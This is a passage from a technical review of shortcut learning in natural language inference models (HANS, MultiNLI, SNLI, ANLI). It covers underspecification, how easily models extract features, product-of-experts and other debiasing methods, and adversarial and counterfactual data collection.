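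Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) [ Σ Var(*c*ᵢ) + Σ Cov(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ) ]

Here *N* is the number of examples, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the model gets example *i* right and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers single examples and the second covers all pairs of different examples. If the answers are unrelated, the second sum is zero. In HANS, a run that gets one swapped sentence right tends to get the others right, so the second sum dominates.

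This effect is strong for the subject-object swaps. If BERT had an independent 19% chance of getting each of the 1,000 examples right, the standard deviation between runs would be 1.2 percentage points, but it was 17. One run on all 1,000 examples therefore estimates BERT's usual accuracy on swaps about as precisely as five independent examples would. The difference between a run that scores 0% and one that scores 66% is closer to a single change in the learned rule than to 660 separate improvements. This makes the variation less dramatic, but it supports the conclusion that runs with the same MultiNLI score had learned different rules.

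### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google gave this problem a general name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random starting values, then determine which of these models a researcher gets.

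One of their illustrations is a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Early case counts fit both versions equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and about 5% in the second. More data from the early weeks would not help a forecaster choose between them.

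D'Amour and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with the larger version of the model. They pretrained it five times from different random starting values and fine-tuned each resulting model 20 times on MultiNLI. The 100 fine-tuned models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the matched set. The rank correlation between this score and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking. The correlation was 0.05 for Naik and colleagues' antonym test, 0.18 for their number test and 0.40 for misspellings. Scores on different challenge sets were mostly weakly related, so a model chosen for its HANS score would not reliably do well on antonyms. HANS accuracy also differed systematically between pretraining runs, although fine-tuning used the same data each time.

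The correlation of 0.07 comes from models that all scored within one point of each other on MultiNLI. A range that narrow makes a relationship hard to detect, so the correlation doesn't show that MultiNLI scores are uninformative in general. Between different models, higher MultiNLI scores have often gone with higher HANS scores, as Tu and colleagues' results below show.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the shortcut improves the in-distribution score. The highest-scoring model must then use the shortcut, and models from repeated training runs should all have the same defect. The word-matching errors look mostly like underspecification, because a model that understood the grammar would label the counterexamples correctly without doing worse on other examples. But all 100 of the smaller BERT models failed on reversed passives, so repeated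 failure can also occur when a better rule would not lower the score.

Clues in the wording of hypotheses are probably closer to a structural failure. When the label of a pair is debatable, a model that has learned the workers' habits can predict the gold label more often than a careful reader who has not. In such cases, a model scores higher on MultiNLI by using these clues, and retraining it with different starting values would not change that.

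### How easily a model can use each feature

Underspecification explains why the data allowed several rules, but not why BERT usually learned the worse one. This is puzzling because BERT's internal representations contain enough information to recover who did what to whom with over 90% accuracy, according to work cited by Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They proposed that whether a fine-tuned model uses a feature of the text depends on how much evidence the training data gives for it and how easily the model can extract it.

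They measured the second with minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values to someone who already has the model's representations of the sentences. To estimate this, a researcher trains a classifier on a small block of examples, counts the bits needed to correct its predictions on the next block, adds that block to the training data and repeats. The total is small if the classifier learns the feature quickly.

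In their first experiment, an LSTM classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was to check whether the sequence contained a 2. The correct rule ranged from checking for a 1, which took 290 bits to transmit, to checking whether the first and last numbers were equal, which took 398,000 bits. The researchers then replaced between 0% and 50% of the 200,000 training examples with ones where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. When the correct rule was to check for a 1, replacing 0.1% was enough for the model to make no errors. When the correct rule was to compare the first and last numbers, the model kept using the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

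In the second experiment, Lovering and colleagues built 20 small datasets of English sentences in which pretrained models had to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Each dataset had a built-in shortcut. In one example, the verb must agree with "teachers", so "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical and "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is not. The shortcut is to accept the sentence if the noun just before the verb is singular. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model became nearly perfect. The easier the correct feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples a model needed (the rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5).

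By this measure, counterexamples to the lexical overlap heuristic make up 0.066% of MultiNLI, a little below the smallest share that Lovering and colleagues tried. MultiNLI's 261 counterexamples are comparable to the 200 that were enough for the easiest number task. The tasks are very different, but the comparison suggests that the small number of counterexamples was not the only obstacle. Comparing the grammatical roles in two sentences is presumably much harder for BERT than noticing that their words match, even though BERT represents the roles.

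Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation and did not show that making a feature easier to extract causes a model to use it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) offers some support for a similar idea, using RoBERTa models pretrained from scratch on between 1 million and 1 billion words. Models with little pretraining already represented the grammatical features tested, but still relied much more on surface features when both fit the fine-tuning data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found a similar tendency in language models trained with rewards instead of labelled examples.

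### Learning from rare counterexamples

Tu and colleagues asked why pretrained models did better than older ones on HANS when nearly all of the training data supported the heuristic. They fine-tuned each model five times, for 20 passes through MultiNLI each time (three is common), and kept the version with the best score on ordinary development examples. HANS accuracy here covers both halves of the test, so a model that always answered "entailment" would get 50%.

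| Model | MultiNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller BERT without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| Smaller BERT | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| Larger BERT | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| Larger RoBERTa | 89.1 | 77.1 |

RoBERTa has the same design as BERT, but its developers pretrained it on about ten times as much text. More pretraining and a larger network therefore both seem to help. If the larger RoBERTa got nearly all the entailment cases right, as other fine-tuned models did, it still got only a little over half of the non-entailment cases right.

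To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers sorted MultiNLI's non-entailment examples by how many of the hypothesis's words were in the premise, and removed those with the most overlap first. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models were close to 50%, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of examples at random had no such effect. Pretraining had made the models better at learning from the few examples that contradicted the heuristic, but had not by itself taught them to reject it.

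The 6.4% is about 25,000 examples, far more than the few hundred with complete overlap. The models must also have learned from pairs in which most but not all of the words matched, so McCoy and colleagues' count of 261 understates the useful evidence in MultiNLI. Even so, their counts fit the HANS results. Because HANS keeps its three groups separate, the relevant counts are 189 for lexical overlap (261 − 72), 14 for subsequences (72 − 58) and 58 for constituents. Average accuracy on the non-entailment cases in the 100 runs of the smaller BERT followed the same order, at 28%, 5% and 13% respectively. With only three groups, this could be a coincidence, and some of the sentence types are harder than others.

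Models also take longer to learn from rare examples. The smaller BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Researchers normally stop training when the MultiNLI score stops improving, and doing so here would have missed most of this gain. Min and colleagues reported in 2025 that training for more than ten passes still raised their BERT models' HANS scores significantly.

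A few hundred counterexamples are not always enough. Tu and colleagues ran the same comparison on Quora Question Pairs, where a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The dataset has 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings. On PAWS, a challenge set of such pairs, the smaller BERT model scored 36.1% and the larger RoBERTa model only 39.5%. Models trained directly on PAWS struggled to reach 90% even with nearly 12,000 examples, whereas models trained on HANS quickly reached 100%. PAWS sentences are more complex than those in HANS and average 21 words rather than 9. These results agree with Lovering and colleagues' finding that a model needs more evidence to learn a feature that is harder to extract.

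### Training on one corpus and testing on another

Testing a model on a different NLI dataset is a simple way to check how much its score depends on its training dataset. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on SNLI, MultiNLI or both and tested them on data from another corpus. On average, accuracy was 24.9 points lower than on test data from the training corpus.

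That average compares scores on different tests, one of which may be harder. BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 84.0% on MultiNLI and 80.4% on SNLI, a drop of only 3.6 points. But SNLI is an easier test, and BERT trained on SNLI scored 90.4% on it. The table compares each model's scores on the same test after training on each corpus. It omits one model whose results were close to the bidirectional LSTM's.

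| Model | MultiNLI test: trained on MultiNLI / SNLI (%) | Difference | SNLI test: trained on SNLI / MultiNLI (%) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 73.1 / 55.7 | 17.4 | 86.1 / 63.8 | 22.3 |
| ESIM | 76.8 / 59.2 | 17.6 | 88.0 / 66.4 | 21.6 |
| KIM | 77.3 / 61.7 | 15.6 | 88.6 / 68.5 | 20.1 |
| ESIM with ELMo, a pretrained language model | 80.2 / 64.2 | 16.0 | 88.6 / 69.1 | 19.5 |
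| BERT, smaller version | 84.0 / 75.5 | 8.5 | 90.4 / 80.4 | 10.0 |

When models were trained on one corpus and tested on the other, BERT's accuracy fell about half as much as that of the older models. Some drop is reasonable for models trained on SNLI, since photo captions teach a model little about government reports. The drop is harder to explain for models trained on MultiNLI, because it covers more varied language and its workers followed nearly the same instructions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggested that the two corpora may have different annotation artifacts.

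On SICK, the models scored between 48% and 59%, when always answering "neutral" would score about 57%. These low scores may partly reflect how SICK was labeled. It seems to use a stricter definition of contradiction, so a model could correctly apply what it learned from SNLI and still be marked wrong. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), which tested models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI on six other datasets, removed all neutral examples to reduce this problem.

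A good result on another corpus can also mislead if both corpora contain the same shortcut. Kannangara and Dutta's small models, which did little better than guessing on HANS, scored 78% on SNLI, about four points below their MultiNLI score. SNLI was collected in the same way as MultiNLI and presumably also has few counterexamples to word matching, so testing on it did not reveal the problem.

### Fine-tuned large language models

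Large language models start with far more pretraining than BERT, which should help them learn from rare counterexamples. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) reports that recent LLMs are much more robust than encoders when the test data differ from the training data. But fine-tuning them on NLI raised their in-distribution scores and caused a large drop on other datasets. Choosing more complex training examples improved results on difficult datasets, as we would expect if ordinary training data contain too few complex examples. The fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models that did well on MultiNLI but poorly on HANS fit the same pattern.

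Differences between training runs also remain a problem. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) measured accuracy over five runs on the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks and found a variance of 18.2 on textual entailment, or a standard deviation of about 4 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the fine-tuning of a language model, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. Scores varied about twice as much as the usual margin of error suggests, because that margin accounts for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs.

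## Training models to rely less on known shortcuts

MultiNLI has too few counterexamples to penalise a model much for using some shortcuts, but researchers can change how strongly the model learns from each example. Most debiasing methods that do this begin with a weak clue model, which is given only the suspected clue. If the clue model labels a training example correctly and confidently, the example probably contains the clue, so the researchers reduce that example's influence on the main model.

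Three groups developed this idea at about the same time in 2019. Two of them used a hypothesis-only classifier as the clue model to counter clues in the hypothesis's wording. To counter word matching, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) used a simple classifier with five features, such as whether all the hypothesis's words are in the premise.

### Product of experts

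All three groups used a method called product of experts. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, give the full derivation. For each label *y*, the method multiplies the main model's probability *m*(*y*) by the clue model's probability *b*(*y*), then rescales the results to add up to 1:

*p*(*y*) = *m*(*y*) *b*(*y*) / Σₖ *m*(*k*) *b*(*k*)

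The training loss is −ln *p*(*y*), where *y* is the correct label, and training updates only the main model. At test time, the researchers discard the clue model and use *m* alone.

Suppose the main model gives each label a probability of one third. The thirds cancel, so the combined probabilities equal the clue model's. If the clue model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The loss in ordinary training would be −ln(1/3), or about 1.10, so the example now changes the main model little. If the clue model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.05, the loss is about 3.0.

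These losses overstate how much more the model learns from the second example. The gradient that raises the main model's score for the correct label has size 1 − *p*(*y*), which is 0.67 in ordinary training, 0.10 when the clue is right and 0.95 when it is wrong. The method therefore works more by reducing what the model learns from examples with helpful clues than by increasing what it learns from the others.

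The method also keeps raising the main model's confidence on counterexamples it already gets right. Suppose the main model gives the correct label 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, while the clue model gives 0.9 to one of the wrong labels and 0.05 to each of the others. The combined probability of the correct label is then only 49%, so the main model has to become more confident to reduce the loss further.

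He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, arrived at the same formula by training the main model to supply what the clue model's scores lacked. They also tried deleting the examples that a hypothesis-only model classified correctly, which lowered BERT's MultiNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 65.5%. With the product, accuracy was 84.3%.

### When the main model overcorrects

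The product is justified if, among examples with the same label, the clue is unrelated to the rest of the example. Clark and colleagues show that, when the labels are equally common,

P(label | example) ∝ P(label | clue) × P(label | rest of the example)

The clue model supplies the first factor, so the main model should learn the second. But sometimes the rest of the example indicates whether the clue is reliable.

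Clark and colleagues built such a case by adding code words to MultiNLI. In 80% of the examples, a code at the start of the hypothesis matched the label 90% of the time, and a marker at the end showed that the example belonged to this group. In the other 20%, the code was random and the marker was different. The clue model's input was only the first code, so it was equally confident in both groups. The main model's input included the marker, and it learned to cancel the clue model's prediction when the code was random.

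Without the clue model, the main model gave the label indicated by a random code an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would have given it 33%. It had learned to avoid the shortcut's answer instead of ignoring the code.

Clark and colleagues addressed this with a variant called learned-mixin, which raises *b*(*y*) to a power that the main model sets for each example. A power of zero switches the clue model off. Learned-mixin brought the average probability back to 34.5% and raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.8%, compared with 78.9% for a model trained with purely random codes. But on some real datasets, the main model switched the clue model off for almost every example and learned the shortcut. Adding a penalty discourages this, but researchers have to choose its strength.

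### Changing the weights or the target probabilities

Example reweighting multiplies each example's ordinary loss by 1 − *b*(*y*), where *b*(*y*) is the probability the clue model gives the correct label, *y*. The weight is 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 0.95 if it is 0.05. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' debiased focal loss raises this weight to a power, normally 2, which reduces 0.1 to 0.01 and 0.95 to about 0.90.

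Reweighting needs examples on which the clue model does badly. In another of Clark and colleagues' tests, the code word almost never matched the correct label, so it ruled out one of the three answers. The clue model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so all the weights were similar. Reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.4%, while the product method reached 77.3%.

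Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, used the weight 1/*b*(*y*), which is meant to make the label unpredictable from the hypothesis. Suppose 100 similar hypotheses include 90 contradictions, 5 neutral examples and 5 entailments. Weights of 1/0.9 for the contradictions and 1/0.05 for the others give every label a total weight of 100. Because each entailment then counts 20 times, an error in estimating a small probability has a large effect. The researchers therefore added a smoothing term that makes the weights more equal.

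Confidence regularisation keeps every example but asks for less certainty when the clue is strong. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, first trained a teacher model in the ordinary way. They then trained an identical model to reproduce the teacher's probabilities after flattening them:

target(*y*) = *t*(*y*)^(1−β) / Σₖ *t*(*k*)^(1−β)

Here *t* is the teacher's probability and β is the clue model's probability for the correct label. Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. If β is 0.9, the targets become 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. If β is 0.05, the correct label's target is still 0.89. The correct label has the highest target in both cases, so the model can learn from the example without becoming confident in the answer.

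### Training against a second classifier

Adversarial training is meant to remove clues to the label from the model's internal representation of the hypothesis. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019), a second classifier learns to predict the label from that representation alone. Training reverses the gradient from this classifier before it reaches the hypothesis encoder, so the encoder learns to make the prediction harder. Researchers need to know that the hypothesis contains such clues, but not which words reveal the label.

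On SNLI, the method lowered an LSTM model's accuracy from 84.2% to 83.6% on the whole test set and from 68.0% to 66.3% on the hard subset, where it should have helped. A second version, which penalized the model for predicting the original label after a random change of premise, lowered accuracy further, to 78.3% and 55.6%.

The first version had not removed the clue either. When Belinkov and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its hypothesis representations, the classifier did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. The original second classifier had failed because the encoder had adapted specifically to it. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that some of the same features are necessary for inference. A model that could no longer detect "not" in a hypothesis would lose part of the sentence's meaning as well as a clue to contradiction.

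### Finding examples with clues automatically

The methods above work only against clues that someone has already identified. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) instead used a small model given both sentences as the clue model, on the theory that a model with little capacity mostly learns shortcuts.

In a second 2020 paper, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych used a full-sized BERT trained on only a small sample. To check that BERT learns shortcuts early, they first added a code for a label to 30% of MultiNLI's examples. When the code gave the correct label in 90% of these, BERT soon scored about 100% on test examples with correct codes and almost 0% on those with wrong ones.

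The briefly trained BERT then served as the clue model for real data. HANS accuracy rose from 61.5% to 68.6% with reweighting, 68.5% with the product and 67.7% with confidence regularisation. Clue models designed around word matching gave similar gains. Kannangara and Dutta's 2026 method for small models also doesn't rely on a named shortcut.

These methods assume that whatever a weak model learns is a shortcut, so they don't require knowing the shortcut in advance. That assumption can fail, because some valid inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal", are also easy to learn.

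### Gains and costs on MultiNLI

The table gives accuracy before and after debiasing for the smaller BERT. The ordinary scores come from the development set in some rows and the test set in others, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Clue targeted | Ordinary MultiNLI (%) | Challenge examples (%) | Figures from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of experts | Hypothesis wording | 83.5 → 83.5 | Hard subset: 75.8 → 76.8 | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
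| Product of experts | Hypothesis wording | 84.6 → 82.8 | Hard subset: 76.8 → 79.8 | Utama and colleagues |
| Confidence regularisation | Hypothesis wording | 84.6 → 84.1 | Hard subset: 76.8 → 78.3 | Utama and colleagues |
| Product of experts | Word matching | 84.2 → 83.0 | HANS: 62.4 → 67.9 | Clark and colleagues |
| Reweighting | Word matching | 84.2 → 83.5 | HANS: 62.4 → 69.2 | Clark and colleagues |
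| Product of experts | Word matching | 84.5 → 84.2 | HANS: 61.9 → 66.3 | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| Debiased focal loss | Word matching | 84.5 → 84.0 | HANS: 61.9 → 69.3 | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| Confidence regularisation | Word matching | 84.6 → 84.7 | HANS: 61.1 → 69.1 | Utama and colleagues |

The gains on the hard subset are small, and some come with losses on the easy one. If about 55% of the matched test set is easy, as Gururangan and colleagues' results imply, then in the second row accuracy on easy examples fell from about 91% to 85% while accuracy on hard ones rose by 3 points. With confidence regularisation, accuracy on easy examples fell only to about 89%. A model that merely stopped using the clues would lose some lucky guesses on easy examples, so part of this loss is probably acceptable.

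The product model's loss of accuracy on ordinary examples also comes partly from learning less during training. Utama and colleagues found that the loss was largely on examples the clue model could solve, which had contributed little to training. Adding the clue model back at test time restored accuracy on ordinary examples, but HANS accuracy fell back to its old level.

Weaker models lost more accuracy. With a clue model based on word overlap, He and colleagues measured a drop on MultiNLI from 84.5% to 81.7% for BERT, from 78.1% to 68.9% for ESIM and from 72.2% to 58.8% for DAM. DAM ignores word order, so it has little else to learn from once training discounts matching words.

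It was also higher when more of the data contained the clue. On Quora Question Pairs, word-overlap features alone can label almost 80% of the training examples. On the PAWS challenge set, the product raised BERT's accuracy from 9.8% to 49.9% on pairs with different meanings, but lowered it from 96.9% to 71.0% on pairs with the same meaning.

BERT's gains of 4 to 8 points on HANS are larger than the typical variation between the averages of several runs. But ordinary fine-tuning of a better pretrained model raised HANS scores more. In Tu and colleagues' study, the smaller RoBERTa reached 74.1% on HANS and also did better than BERT on MultiNLI. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data had brought BERT close to 100%, although this required knowing the test's sentence patterns.

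### What the researchers knew about the test

Debiasing for HANS also used some knowledge of the test, since several features in the clue models directly copy the heuristics that McCoy and colleagues designed HANS to expose. A higher score therefore shows that a method can counter a shortcut researchers have already described. It is weaker evidence that the model would do well on a test its developers had not anticipated.

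Some researchers also chose settings by their HANS scores, because HANS has no separate development set. Clark and colleagues did this for the penalty in learned-mixin, which they called an important caveat. The model scored 66.2% on HANS with the penalty and 64.0% without it. For a fair comparison, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues then tuned the power in their focal loss the same way. This raised HANS accuracy from 69.3% to 72.0% but lowered MultiNLI accuracy from 84.0% to 82.8%, a trade that no one could have known was worthwhile without access to HANS.

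Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested product models trained on SNLI on 12 other datasets. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.8 points on ten of them and fell slightly on the two MultiNLI sets, which share SNLI's clues. They tuned the strength of debiasing on each dataset's development data, so these modest gains are somewhat optimistic.

Zhang and colleagues' results for DIIN trained on MultiNLI show how much such a choice matters. JOCI is the commonsense dataset on which MultiNLI's clues tend to point to the wrong label.

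| Smoothing | MultiNLI, matched (%) | Hard subset (%) | JOCI (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reweighting | 76.2 | 66.2 | 41.2 |
| 0.10 | 71.5 | 66.1 | 48.8 |
| 0.02 | 66.7 | 62.2 | 48.6 |

Zhang and colleagues thought the 0.02 setting removed the clues best, because a hypothesis-only model trained with it did little better than chance. But the milder setting did as well on JOCI and better on everything else.

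### Shortcuts that remain

Training a model to rely less on one shortcut may not reduce its reliance on another. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT with a hypothesis-only clue model, it scored 60.4% on HANS, slightly below the 61.9% from ordinary training. When they targeted word matching, accuracy on the hard subset rose by only 0.4 points. Multiplying in the predictions of both clue models improved accuracy by 1.1 points on the hard subset and 6.2 points on HANS.

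With a hypothesis-only clue model, He and colleagues got a very different result. On the lexical overlap part of HANS, BERT's F1 score for non-entailment rose from 7.8 to 79.8. Debiasing alone seems unlikely to explain this, because a hypothesis-only model cannot detect words that match the premise. Longer training is one likely reason. They trained the debiased BERT for eight passes through the data and the ordinary one for four, and Tu and colleagues found that longer training alone raises HANS accuracy. Chance differences between runs could also have contributed.

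Part of the gain from confidence regularisation appears even without a clue model. Training BERT to copy its teacher's unflattened probabilities raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%, about 40% of the full method's gain.

Debiasing helped much less on Naik and colleagues' stress tests. When the hypothesis ended in "and false is not true", ordinary BERT had an F1 score of 2.4 for entailment. The three versions debiased by He and colleagues scored between 4.3 and 17.9. The researchers suggested that the odd phrase may disturb a model in ways unrelated to negation or overlap.

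Debiasing can also improve a model's answers while the model still represents the clue. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021), a simple classifier predicted from BERT's internal representation whether all the hypothesis's words were in the premise. The classifier was right 88.8% of the time when BERT had ordinary training and 93.0% when BERT was debiased with one method that used a small clue model. The same debiasing raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment cases for lexical overlap from 39% to 74%. Across methods, models that relied less on the shortcut tended to represent it more clearly.

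A model has to detect matching words to discount them, so this result is less paradoxical than it sounds. Product training may even encourage this detection, because the main model can cancel the clue model's prediction only if it detects the clue. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore give good reason not to equate a higher HANS score with the removal of a clue, but they don't show that the improvement in the model's answers is illusory.

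### What examples with clues can teach

Reducing an example's influence makes sense if the main model would otherwise learn only the shortcut from it. In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested this assumption on 5,381 MultiNLI examples that an ordinary BERT and a hypothesis-only BERT had both labelled correctly. They deleted one token at a time and measured how much each model's score for the correct label changed. If the two models relied on the same words in the hypothesis, the changes should follow a similar pattern.

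The patterns used by the hypothesis-only model and the full model differed substantially in 32% of the examples. In one, the hypothesis-only model relied mostly on "never" to predict contradiction, while the full model also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis. Two annotators judged samples of the comparisons, and their judgements closely matched the automatic measure. The models differed least often on contradictions, so the case for reducing the weight of examples is strongest for that label.

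Amirkhani and Pilehvar concluded that reducing the weight of all these examples wastes training data. They did not train a model that kept the useful third, so how much is wasted is unknown. They also acknowledged that a model using different words may be using a different shortcut. Still, their result fits the losses on ordinary examples, and it is a reason to prefer methods such as confidence regularisation that preserve some of what a model can learn from each example.

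### A 2026 version of the method

In April 2026, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) tested debiasing on SNLI with ELECTRA-small, a pretrained encoder with 14 million parameters. Accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, and the model agreed with a hypothesis-only model on 45.0% of examples, down from 49.9%.

The second figure is hard to interpret because even a perfect model would agree with the clue model whenever the clue model was right. The paper gives the clue model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. Only the lower figure is possible here, because if the clue model were right 57.7% of the time, a model that was right 89.1% of the time would agree with it on at least 46.8% of examples, more than the 45.0% reported for the debiased model. If the clue model's accuracy is 45.8%, a perfect model would agree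 with it 45.8% of the time, so the debiased model's 45.0% is about what good inference would produce.

Despite its name, the method reweights examples and does not multiply probabilities. Each example's weight depends on how confident the clue model is in its top label, whether or not that label is correct. The method therefore also reduces the influence of examples in which a strong clue points to the wrong label, whereas the 2019 methods emphasise them. On 150 SNLI examples with negation and many shared words, the debiased model scored 82.7% and the ordinary one 78.9%, a difference of about six examples. The study did not test the model on HANS or SNLI's hard subset, so its results cannot be compared directly with the earlier gains.

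## Collecting data with fewer clues

Debiasing changes how much a model learns from examples that contain clues. Other researchers instead paid people to write harder examples, edited or deleted existing ones, or altered the writing task that had produced the clues.

### Writing examples that fool a model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built the ANLI dataset by paying crowdworkers to write hypotheses that a strong model would label wrongly. They reasoned that if a model relies on a clue, people can fool it by writing examples where the clue points to the wrong label, and these examples can then be added to the training data.

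Each writer received a short passage and a label, wrote a hypothesis to fit the label, and then saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If the model was wrong, the writer explained why it might have failed, and two other people checked the label, with a third settling any disagreement. One passage defines melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" contradicts this, but the model predicted "entailment", perhaps because most of the important words match.

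The researchers collected the examples in three rounds. After each round, they trained a new model on older datasets and the examples collected so far, and the next round's writers had to fool that model. From the second round on, they used several RoBERTa models and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model.

| Round | Model to fool | Passages from | Training examples | Test examples | Hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check (%) |
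| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Larger BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1 |
| 3 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6 |

ANLI's training data include hypotheses that the model labelled correctly, but its test sets contain only those that fooled it. A low score therefore does not mean that a model gets most inferences wrong. Even when people were trying to fool RoBERTa, fewer than one in ten of their hypotheses fooled it and passed the check.

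The next table gives accuracy on the three test sets, where random guessing would score 33%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured the OLMo scores and corrected them for the model's preference for particular answers.

| Model | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
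| RoBERTa, with ANLI and a fact-checking dataset added | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| The same, with hypotheses only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| OLMo 3 32B, prompted (2026) | 74.0 | 61.1 | 56.8 |

BERT scored zero in round 1 because that test set consists of examples it got wrong. By November 2026, the eight LLMs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested averaged between 51% and 78% over the three rounds, without training on ANLI. They did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which probably do better.

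ANLI still contains clues. The hypothesis-only RoBERTa beat guessing by 9 to 16 points, and in 2026 a simple word-based classifier scored 42% to 43% on each round, compared with 54% on MultiNLI. In rounds 2 and 3, adding the premise raised RoBERTa's score by only about two points. Nie and colleagues concluded that the examples were extremely difficult, but selection probably also contributed to the small gain. The writers kept examples that similar RoBERTa models had misclassified even with the premise, so the premise would help another RoBERTa model less than usual.

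Models may also have learned the habits of particular writers. Some ANLI test examples came from people who wrote none of the training data, and models trained on ANLI scored 3 to 5 points lower on these than on the full test set. Nie and colleagues considered the difference negligible.

Adding ANLI to the training data left RoBERTa's MultiNLI accuracy at about 91%. On Naik and colleagues' stress tests, it raised accuracy on numbers from 62.1% to 80.6%. Accuracy barely changed when the hypothesis ended in "and true is true" (67.9% before, 67.4% after) or "and false is not true" (61.9% before, 62.2% after). ANLI's crowdworkers had little reason to write such phrases, but they often used numbers to fool BERT.

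*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) showed how the content of ANLI changed with the model. A linguist spent several hundred hours labelling the kinds of reasoning needed for all 3,200 development examples. Reasoning about numbers mattered in 41% of the examples in round 1 and 20% in round 3. Basic inferences, such as those involving negation, comparison or cause and effect, rose from 31% to 50%. Williams and colleagues argue that once a model has trained on many examples with numbers, writers find it harder to fool that way and try something else. The third round also used more varied passages, which may account for part of the change.

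Some of the tricks produced labels that can become outdated. One passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film. The hypothesis that *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old" has the gold label entailment, which was correct in 2019. A model tested in 2026 that took the current date into account would reject the hypothesis and be marked wrong.

### Small edits that change the label

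For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowdworkers to edit existing SNLI pairs instead of writing new ones. Workers edited each pair to fit each of the other two labels, changing no more than necessary. Some edited the hypothesis and others the premise. Three more workers checked each result. This produced 6,664 edited training pairs and 1,600 edited test pairs.

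One of their examples has the premise "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise."

| Hypothesis | Label |
| --- | --- |
| The man has no glasses. (original) | contradiction |
| The man wears glasses. | entailment |
| The man wears bifocals. | neutral |

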